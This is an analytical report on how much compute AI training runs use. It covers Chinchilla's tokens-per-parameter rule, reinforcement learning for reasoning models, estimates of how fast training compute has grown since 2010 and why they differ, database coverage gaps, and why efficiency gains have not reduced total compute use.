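The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the principle of equal growth. Hoffmann's published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, are unequal, which means the best ratio rises slowly with compute. For a model with 67 billion parameters, Hoffmann's first method gives 1.5 trillion tokens and the formula gives 4.1 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, notes that other groups also found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. One of them found that the best ratio is lower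 for higher-quality text.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind chose 70 billion for Chinchilla. The smaller model did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| 62 varied language tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
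| Guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| School reading comprehension, harder set (RACE-h) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

On the exam questions, Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four. It also beat MT-NLG, which had over seven times as many parameters, on most of the tests given to both.

The comparison has some weaknesses. DeepMind also changed the method for updating the weights and the way text is split into tokens, and the first change improved results by itself. Because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues warn of this problem for text-prediction tests and put more weight on exams and question answering. They also compared only two large training runs. Still, the much smaller Chinchilla did better so consistently that the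 results are strong evidence Gopher was trained on too little text for its size.

The result raised the amount of data and compute that developers needed to use a large model well. By the first method's estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, which takes 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 12 times what OpenAI used. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, nine times DeepMind's whole collection, and 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinchilla showed that developers could get more from the same compute, but also that very large models were worth building only with far more compute than anyone had yet used.

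### Why later models train on even more text

The rule of 20 minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute. It does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. A company with many users may therefore prefer a smaller model trained for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained, to make them cheap to run.

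Hoffmann's formula can show the trade-off. To match Chinchilla's predicted loss, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 14.5 trillion tokens:

| | 70 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14.5 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Compute per token in use | 140 billion FLOP | 20 billion FLOP |

Training the smaller model takes 2.8 × 10²³ more FLOP, but running it takes 120 billion fewer FLOP per token. The savings equal the extra training compute after about 2.3 trillion tokens, which 100 million people each using 1,000 tokens a day would reach in 23 days. These numbers are only approximate because the example applies the formula well outside the mix of model size and training text that DeepMind recommends.

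DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 400 per active parameter and 22 per total parameter. Both ratios are far above GPT-3's 1.7. Neither is strictly comparable with Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which comes from models that use every parameter on every token.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters now varies so widely that we can no longer infer a model's size from its training compute. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model with 2.8 trillion active parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or one with about 630 billion at DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400. Both calculations assume that all the compute went into predicting text, which is unlikely for a recent model.

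### Training without a fixed dataset

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's attempts provide the training data. A developer can always produce more by running the model again, so the supply of data depends mainly on how much compute is available.

An early example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Before each move, it looked ahead with about 1,600 simulations, most of which required running its neural network on a possible future position. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's move choices more closely and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network played the next games, so the program then learned from stronger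 play.

The larger of DeepMind's two versions played 29 million games in 40 days. Its network has 78 main convolutional layers, each with 256 filters that cover a 3 × 3 area of the board and combine 256 numbers at each point. Applying one such layer at all 361 points takes 361 × 9 × 256 × 256, or about 213 million, multiply-adds. Running the whole network once therefore takes about 33 billion FLOP. If an average game lasts 200 moves, playing the games took:

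29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 33 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Learning from the games took nearly 500 times less compute than playing them. DeepMind made 3.1 million updates with 2,048 positions each, which comes to about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the backward passes. The network has only about 46 million parameters, fewer than AlexNet, but its training, including self-play, took about as much compute as GPT-3's did three years later. AlphaGo Zero used so much more compute than other systems of its time that including it noticeably changes estimates of the overall trend.

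Go suits this method unusually well because a program can simulate the game perfectly and always tell who won, which is true of few real tasks. Researchers could therefore use huge amounts of compute on a small network for Go, but they could not simply transfer the method to writing or medicine.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI brought reinforcement learning to reasoning in language models with o1, released in 2024. Such a model first learns to predict text during pretraining. It then practises on difficult problems, often in mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

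This stage was small at first. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large improvement over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to the new method rather than to a large increase in training compute. OpenAI then scaled up the method while developing o3. It reported that increasing both training compute and the amount of reasoning per answer by another factor of ten still brought clear gains, the same pattern of better performance with more compute that it had seen in pretraining.

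In mid-2025, The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* put typical reasoning stages at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the total compute of the largest training runs. The stage took about 140,000 chip-hours for one NVIDIA model. These figures are hard to compare because some developers also train on worked solutions written by other models and do not always say whether their figures include this.

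When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pretraining, which was a large change. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. If half of that was reinforcement learning, the stage used at least 250 times as much compute as the typical reinforcement learning stages above. The chart gave only rough proportions, and leading developers have published little about the split in later models.

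More training data does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

### Equal loss, different ability

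The clearest published evidence of what the second stage adds comes from Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In December 2026, his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compared OpenAI's pretraining losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The losses measure how well each model predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

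| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. The likely reason is that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o or a very similar one. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* says OpenAI made them by further training existing base models, though OpenAI keeps the exact relationships secret. OpenAI put much more effort into pretraining GPT-4.5, which has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 140, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

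The comparison shows that pretraining loss does not capture a large part of what current training achieves, and that companies can gain a lot by using compute after pretraining. It does not isolate the effect of extra reinforcement learning, because reasoning models also use more compute for each answer and OpenAI may have changed other parts of their training.

Pretraining still matters, however. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Better methods may account for much of this. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, at most about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

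### How far reinforcement learning can grow

Compute for reinforcement learning could grow very quickly at first because it started as a small share of the total. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training run's compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. If it takes up half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* therefore predicted in 2025 that jumps like the one from o1 to o3 would slow down within about a year. OpenAI announced o3 about four months after o1. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, a stage that used 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 10²⁶ in eight months.

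Each attempt also teaches the model relatively little. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time. Generating the 160,000 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and training on them takes another 3.6 × 10¹⁶. The model gets only 16 verdicts of right or wrong to learn from. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would give it about 160,000 answers to learn from, using three quarters of the total compute. The verdicts can still be more useful, because the model is rewarded for solving the problem and not just for imitating text.

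In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found from OpenAI's test results that letting a reasoning model reason 100 times as long improved it about as much as training it with 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that further increases in reinforcement learning will soon be impractical and that most later gains will have to come from longer reasoning. This conclusion depends on results from a small family of models, and a better training method could change the ratio. The costs also differ, since a developer pays for training once but for longer reasoning with every answer.

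### Compute for longer answers

A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP to write an answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs 41 times as much, not counting the extra attention computation that long texts require. Answering a billion such questions a day with reasoning would use as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's main training stage in just over two days, compared with about three months without reasoning.

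None of this counts as training compute, so it does not appear in the trend since 2010. But it adds to demand for the same chips and affects how developers train models. The more tokens a model generates for each answer, the more a company saves by keeping the number of active parameters low and training the model for longer.

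## How fast training compute has grown and why the estimates differ

Since 2010, the training compute of well-known models has grown by a factor of about four to five a year. Individual estimates of the doubling time range from 3.4 months to more than two years, mainly because analysts looked at different models over different periods.

Most of the estimates come from the same method. Analysts plot each model's training compute against its publication date on a scale where each step up is a tenfold increase, so steady exponential growth forms a straight line. They then find the line that best fits the points. If the line rises by 0.63 orders of magnitude a year, compute grows by a factor of 10^0.63, or about 4.3, a year. Models near the beginning and end of the period affect the slope most.

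### OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the first widely read estimate. They estimated the training compute of 15 systems, beginning with AlexNet in 2012, and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5 times a year. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. This is consistent with the doubling time. An increase of 300,000 times is about 18.2 doublings, which would take 62 months at that pace, and the two systems are 61 months apart.

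OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size have little effect on the estimated doubling time. If AlphaGo Zero used twice as much compute as OpenAI estimated, the doubling time would fall only from 3.4 months to 3.2.

The choice of systems matters much more. Amodei and Hernandez picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail for an estimate. Their trend therefore describes the experiments that used the most compute in those years. They left out important results that took little compute, which they list in an appendix. One of these is the first transformer, which they estimate took about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero appeared four months later and took roughly 18,000 times as much, although the transformer has had far more influence on later models.

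The estimated doubling time also depends on the endpoint. OpenAI's figures give 3.5 months from AlexNet to Google's neural translation system of September 2016, but 5.0 months from AlexNet to Xception, a Google image network published a month later. The compute figure for the translation system includes a guessed factor of 32, because Google had trained the deployed system on much more data than the version in its paper. Without that factor, the doubling time to September 2016 would be 5.4 months.

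OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would not continue in the short term.

### An apparent stall after 2017

Three years later, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) added newer systems to OpenAI's graph and concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The largest training runs had doubled in compute about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. By these estimates, GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier. At that rate, compute would take more than four years to double. If AlphaGo Zero's compute is instead estimated from the number of games it played, as in the previous section, the two systems used almost the same amount.

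Lyzhov estimated that staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's by early 2021, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The shortfall looks even larger when measured from AlphaGo Zero, because twelve doublings in 41 months would have brought the largest run to nearly 3,000 times GPT-3's compute.

The growth rate OpenAI reported didn't last. But a comparison between record holders depends on just two systems, and AlphaGo Zero was unusual because nearly all its compute went into self-play. Training compute for other kinds of model grew enormously while AlphaGo Zero held the record. OpenAI's GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train in 2018, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. GPT-3 took 17,000 times as much two years later.

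### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues set out to explain both results with a larger dataset. They collected 123 systems that had advanced the state of the art, received more than 1,000 citations or been important in some comparable way. They excluded a few with unusually low compute. Using 98 of these systems, they estimated that training compute has doubled every 5.6 months since 2010, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months.

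They also proposed dividing the history of machine learning into three eras, with slow growth before 2010, then the deep learning era, and then what they call the large-scale era, which began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. From then on, a few large companies trained models with a hundred or more times the usual amount of compute. In their main analysis, compute doubled every 9.9 months across 16 of these large models and every 5.7 months across 72 ordinary ones.

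The table shows how they reconciled their results with the earlier ones. It splits the data in December 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess.

| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8–6.2 |
| All | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3–7.1 |
| All | Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9–6.8 |
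| Very large | Sept 2015 – Dec 2017 | 7 | 3.0 months | 2.1–3.5 |
| Very large | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 15 | 8.7 months | 5.4–14.6 |
| Ordinary | Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 24 | 4.5 months | 3.2–7.8 |
| Ordinary | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 47 | 4.2 months | 3.1–6.0 |

In the larger dataset, training compute doubled every 3.7 months over the years OpenAI studied, close to OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months. For ordinary models alone, it doubled every 4.5 months. The combined trend is steeper because the early years contain only ordinary models and the last two also contain very large ones. Lyzhov looked only at the largest systems after 2017, and training compute for very large models grew much more slowly in those years.

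In the third row, compute appears to grow more slowly over the whole period than in either half because the trend lines for the two halves don't meet. The Go programs pull up the first line, which ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. A single line through both halves is flatter because of that drop. An analyst who splits the data at an unusually large model can therefore find fast growth on both sides of the split.

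Sevilla and colleagues thought the table could show either a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017 or a new group of very large models splitting off from a main trend that continued as before. They preferred the second reading because the single fast trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017 and the large projects seemed to have had exceptional budgets. Rough outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and that of GPT-3 at $4.6 million.

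The statistical case for a separate group is weak, though. The researchers first picked out the very large models by eye, then looked for a rule that would select the same ones. Under that rule, a model counts as very large if its compute, measured in orders of magnitude, is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published at around the same time. If the average is 10²⁰ FLOP and the standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude, the threshold is 10^(20 + 0.76 × 1.5), or about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

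Such a rule will always produce a group of very large models. In a bell curve with no separate group, 22% of values lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. In the data for 2016 to 2022, 19 of 79 models (24%) passed the threshold. The growth of the ordinary models is also steady partly because the rule removes the largest models from that group.

Moving the threshold changes the growth rates only a little. The doubling time for very large models ranges from 10.3 to 11.6 months when the group contains 20 to 32 models. But the gap between the two groups was shrinking. The trend line for very large models started about 1,300 times above the line for ordinary ones in 2016 and was about 30 times above it by early 2022. At those rates, ordinary models would have overtaken very large ones in about 2027. The large-scale era therefore looks more like a burst of expensive projects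 that the rest of the field was catching up with than a lasting second trend. Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in the distinction.

### Four to five times a year

In 2024, Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010. They also replaced the old rule for identifying the largest models with a simpler one, which counted a model as a frontier model if it was among the ten with the most training compute on the day of its release. The last column of the table converts their results with the formula for doubling times.

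| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 – May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7–4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Notable | Feb 2022 – May 2024 | 4.4 times | 1.5–11.8 | 5.6 months |
| Frontier | 2010 – May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9–5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Frontier | about 2018 – May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6–4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 – May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4–12.2 | 3.7 months |
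| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 – May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1–7.3 | 5.2 months |

The 27 months of data in the second row are too few to establish the growth rate. They are consistent with growth as slow as before 2010 and with growth as fast as OpenAI's original trend.

The estimate also depends on how the largest models are defined. Under the old rule, the same data would have given growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010 instead of 5.3. Over 14 years, those rates lead to totals that differ by a factor of about 150. Changing the number of models in the new definition has much less effect. Sevilla and Roldán tried every number from five to twenty, and growth stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year.

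Training compute for frontier models grew faster before 2018 than afterwards. Two joined lines fitted the data better than one in every random resample, so the slowdown is well supported. Its estimated size depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, two versions of AlphaGo from the same year. Sevilla and Roldán left both out to get the table's figure of 4.2 times a year after the break. Including them lowers that figure to 3.3, because two very high points just before the break make the earlier line steeper and the later one flatter.

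Training compute for language models grew 9.5 times a year because in 2017 they used far less than the largest systems for games and images, which left them room to grow faster than the frontier. They reached the frontier in about mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3, and the compute used by the largest language models has since grown at about the same rate as the frontier. The estimate for OpenAI's main GPT models is even higher, at 10.9 times a year, but it comes from only five models and has an interval of 4.0 to 62.6.

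Sevilla and Roldán put the overall growth in training compute at four to five times a year. They tested that rate by extrapolating from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to two later models that set compute records, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

| | Growth of 4 times a year | Growth of 5 times a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

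The match is good, but it overstates the method's accuracy because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were among the models used to calculate the growth rates. A fairer test uses only what analysts could have known in 2020. By then, training compute had grown 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Extrapolating those rates would have given between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023. GPT-4's training compute falls within that range, but the upper end is nearly nine times the lower.

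Sevilla and Roldán also looked for signs that the growth rate among notable models was rising. Steady exponential growth fitted the data about as well as any alternative, though they could not rule out an acceleration.

### Growth rates at the end of 2026

The latest figures for notable models are close to the earlier ones. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported growth of about 4.3 times a year since 2010, or a doubling every 5.7 months. For frontier language models, Epoch AI's dashboard still showed growth of 5 times a year in November 2026, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, and a total increase of about 10,000 times since 2020. Epoch AI now defines the frontier as the top five models instead of the top ten, but the 2024 tests suggest this change should have little effect on the rate.

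xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Grok 4 passed it in July, and GPT-6 Astra now has the highest estimate. The top seven models in Our World in Data's chart all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is plausible given what OpenAI has disclosed about its hardware. OpenAI pretrained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas and calls it the company's largest training project so far, according to Lü Qian (2026) of the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The GPUs were NVIDIA Blackwell chips, and each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilization, 100,000 of them would take about 124 days to reach the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If OpenAI used 8-bit numbers and got twice the speed, training would take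 about 62 days. Both are reasonable lengths for a training run, so this check could not detect a factor-of-two error in the estimate.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra

One simple test of the trend is to compare GPT-6 Astra directly with earlier models. The growth rates below come from arithmetic on published estimates and the counts in earlier sections, not from a trend fitted in a study.

| Starting model | Date | FLOP | Increase to GPT-6 Astra | Growth per year | Doubling time |
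|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Sept 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2 billion times | 4.6 times | 5.4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3,000 times | 2.5 times | 9.2 months |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 52 million times | 8.6 times | 3.9 months |
| T5 | Oct 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | 28,000 times | 4.4 times | 5.6 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3,000 times | 3.6 times | 6.5 months |
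| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 47 times | 3.0 times | 7.5 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 15 months |

From GPT-3 onwards, growth comes to 3.6 times a year, well below the 5 times that Epoch AI reports for roughly the same period. If growth since GPT-3 had been 5 times a year, the largest run of September 2026 would have taken about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Even growth of 4 times a year would have led to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice that estimate.

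Much of the gap comes from starting with GPT-3, which used far more compute than other language models when it appeared. T5, released seven months earlier, had used about a tenth as much, and starting from T5 gives growth of 4.4 times a year. Epoch AI fits its trend line to the top five models at each point in time, so in 2020 the line passes well below GPT-3. Other developers then trained models with about as much compute as GPT-3, which makes the line steeper but doesn't raise the record for training compute.

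Errors in the estimates could explain some of the rest of the gap. If GPT-6 Astra took three times as much compute as estimated, growth from GPT-3 would be 4.3 times a year, still less than 5.

The comparison with Grok 4 is weaker evidence. Compute less than doubled in the 14 months between the two models, while growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied it by 6.5. But suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the smallest margin Epoch AI assigns, and the errors are independent. The true change could then be anything from a 60% fall to a ninefold rise, a range that includes the 6.5-fold rise. The largest known run also tends to grow in jumps. It hardly grew in the 31 months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, then grew about 64-fold in the next 34 months.

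Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs may nevertheless have slowed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI could have used more, but that would have taken longer, and it faced strong pressure from competitors. Its projected spending on computing for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the compute behind GPT-5 probably grew if experiments are included, even though a trend that counts only final training runs shows a fall.

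Very large training runs also take chips away from other work. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's, would need at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 GPUs that OpenAI had at the time. OpenAI also needed those chips to answer users and run experiments. By 2026 it had newer chips, so just over 100,000 could be enough.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis of the limits on future training runs, estimated growth from hardware instead of from models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips with a combined peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The analysis projected that OpenAI's Texas site would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, with a combined speed of about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Combined speed would therefore grow about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55 times a year, close to the 3.6 times a year measured from GPT-3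 to GPT-6 Astra.

The two numbers match partly by coincidence, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on only about a quarter of that many chips. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the full site could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size in September 2026 would have put growth since GPT-3 at 4.5 times a year, within Epoch AI's interval. OpenAI already plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The apparent slowdown since GPT-4 could therefore be temporary, and a single large run in 2027 would remove much of it.

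### How models get into the database

Nearly all estimates since 2022 come from one database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's *AI Models* traces the database to the 123 systems in the 2022 paper. Later analyses added models and revised some estimates, but kept many of the same entries and the same basic idea of what makes a model notable.

Epoch AI has since raised the citation threshold for notable models from 1,000 to 5,000 and lets its staff add models they judge equally notable. It also counts a model as notable if training it cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars and at least 1% as much as training the most expensive model so far.

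The cost criterion makes the growth trend for notable models steeper, because it selects models that used a lot of compute. Hardly any model of the early 2010s cost $1 million to train, while many recent ones do, so the criterion adds large models mainly to the later years. It cannot explain much of the growth, since the 2022 paper found a similar rate without it. The frontier trend largely avoids this problem because it includes only the largest models from each year.

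Coverage is also uneven across years. In June 2026, the database held 283 language and vision models from 2010 to 2018 and 2,337 from the years since. Small recent models are easier to find than small old ones, and adding many of them lowers the average for recent years, which makes growth look slower than it was. Sevilla and colleagues noted that adding less-cited papers evenly across the years would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope, but nobody has shown that the additions were even. The notability rule limits this effect by leaving out most small models, but it also leaves out many large ones. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train, and only 156 of them counted as notable.

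The database favours work published in English and in academic papers, and it cannot include models that companies have kept secret. To find large models it might have missed, Epoch AI reviews the releases of companies known to own enough chips to train one. It then searches public test results for models that score as well as the weakest ones known to have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, as its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* describes. This search would miss a model from a little-known developer that used a great deal of compute but performed badly, and such a model could affect the record even if it didn't change anyone's view of the state of the art.

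### Models with no compute figure

Missing data is the most serious weakness. Epoch AI has compute figures for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. The share is about half among notable models, and the gaps among the newest leading models matter most. There were gaps earlier too. Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of 70 notable models from 2023 that involved a new training run.

Many of the available figures are Epoch AI's estimates, not the developers' own. *Computation used to train notable AI models* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two, so readers can see how much of its chart depends on outside estimates.

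The missing models could bias the trend in either direction. Companies that publish nothing may be hiding unusually large training runs, in which case compute has grown faster than estimated. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took far less compute than GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used, so adding them would lower the recent average for leading models.

As a rough calculation, suppose the missing figures make the trend line for notable models ten times too low in 2026, and that this error has built up steadily since 2010. Correcting it would raise estimated growth from 4.3 times a year to 5.0. If the same error had built up since 2020, correcting it would raise the estimate for frontier language models from 5 times a year to about 7.3, and correcting an equally large error in the other direction would lower it to about 3.4. Large gaps in the data therefore have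 little effect on the estimated growth rate since 2010, but the rate since 2020 depends heavily on models whose developers have not said how much compute they used.

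## Why more efficient algorithms did not lower total compute use

Better methods have greatly reduced the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, while the largest training runs have used more and more compute. People often confuse these two quantities, so they may take an efficient new model as a sign that demand for compute is about to fall.

### The falling cost of a fixed result

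In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that training a network to match AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP instead of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ (cited in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). But AlphaGo Zero, the largest known training run of those seven years, used about 660,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

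Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed published results for 103 transformers and 127 other language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 22,000 in just under ten years. Over the same period, the factor would be about 8 million with a 5-month halving time and about 300 with a 14-month one. Over roughly the same decade, the compute developers used for training rose by seven orders of magnitude.

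The factor of 22,000 may be too high because newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 critique by Whitfill, who argues that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold.

Patel and Han (2026) avoided that problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by holding compute fixed. They took one published recipe for building a language model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, about half of what GPT-1 took. Losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

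At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Newer collections draw on the whole web, and some of their makers train a separate model to pick out the most useful text. The gains from data and recipes were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44-fold in six years. The match with the AlexNet figure is a coincidence.

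For recent leading models, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a much faster fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, by a factor of about six each year. It bases this estimate on many tests placed on a common scale.

| Study | Level of performance held fixed | Total fall in compute | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 44-fold in seven years | 1.7-fold | 15 months |
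| Ho and colleagues | Loss on text | 22,000-fold in about ten years | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy tests | about 44-fold in six years | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Epoch AI | Combined score on many tests | – | about 6-fold | 4.6 months |

The rates differ partly because the studies hold different things fixed, but all of them are large. If developers had wanted only to repeat the results of 2012, their training runs would have come to need almost no compute.

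### Why cheaper results led to larger runs

When greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource, the extra use offsets part of the saving and can even exceed it. Economists call this a rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's total coal consumption by making steam power worthwhile for more purposes.

Suppose a developer can train a small, medium or large model, and each size takes ten times as much compute as the one before. New methods then cut the compute for all three to a quarter of what it was. The values in the table are invented.

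| Model | Value to the developer | Cost before | Profit before | Cost after | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | $2.5 million | $27.5 million |
| Medium | $90 million | $100 million | –$10 million | $25 million | $65 million |
| Large | $270 million | $1,000 million | –$730 million | $250 million | $20 million |

Before the improvement, only the small model makes a profit, so the developer spends $10 million on compute. Afterwards, the medium model is the most profitable, and the developer spends $25 million. Each model now costs a quarter as much, but compute use has risen 2.5-fold.

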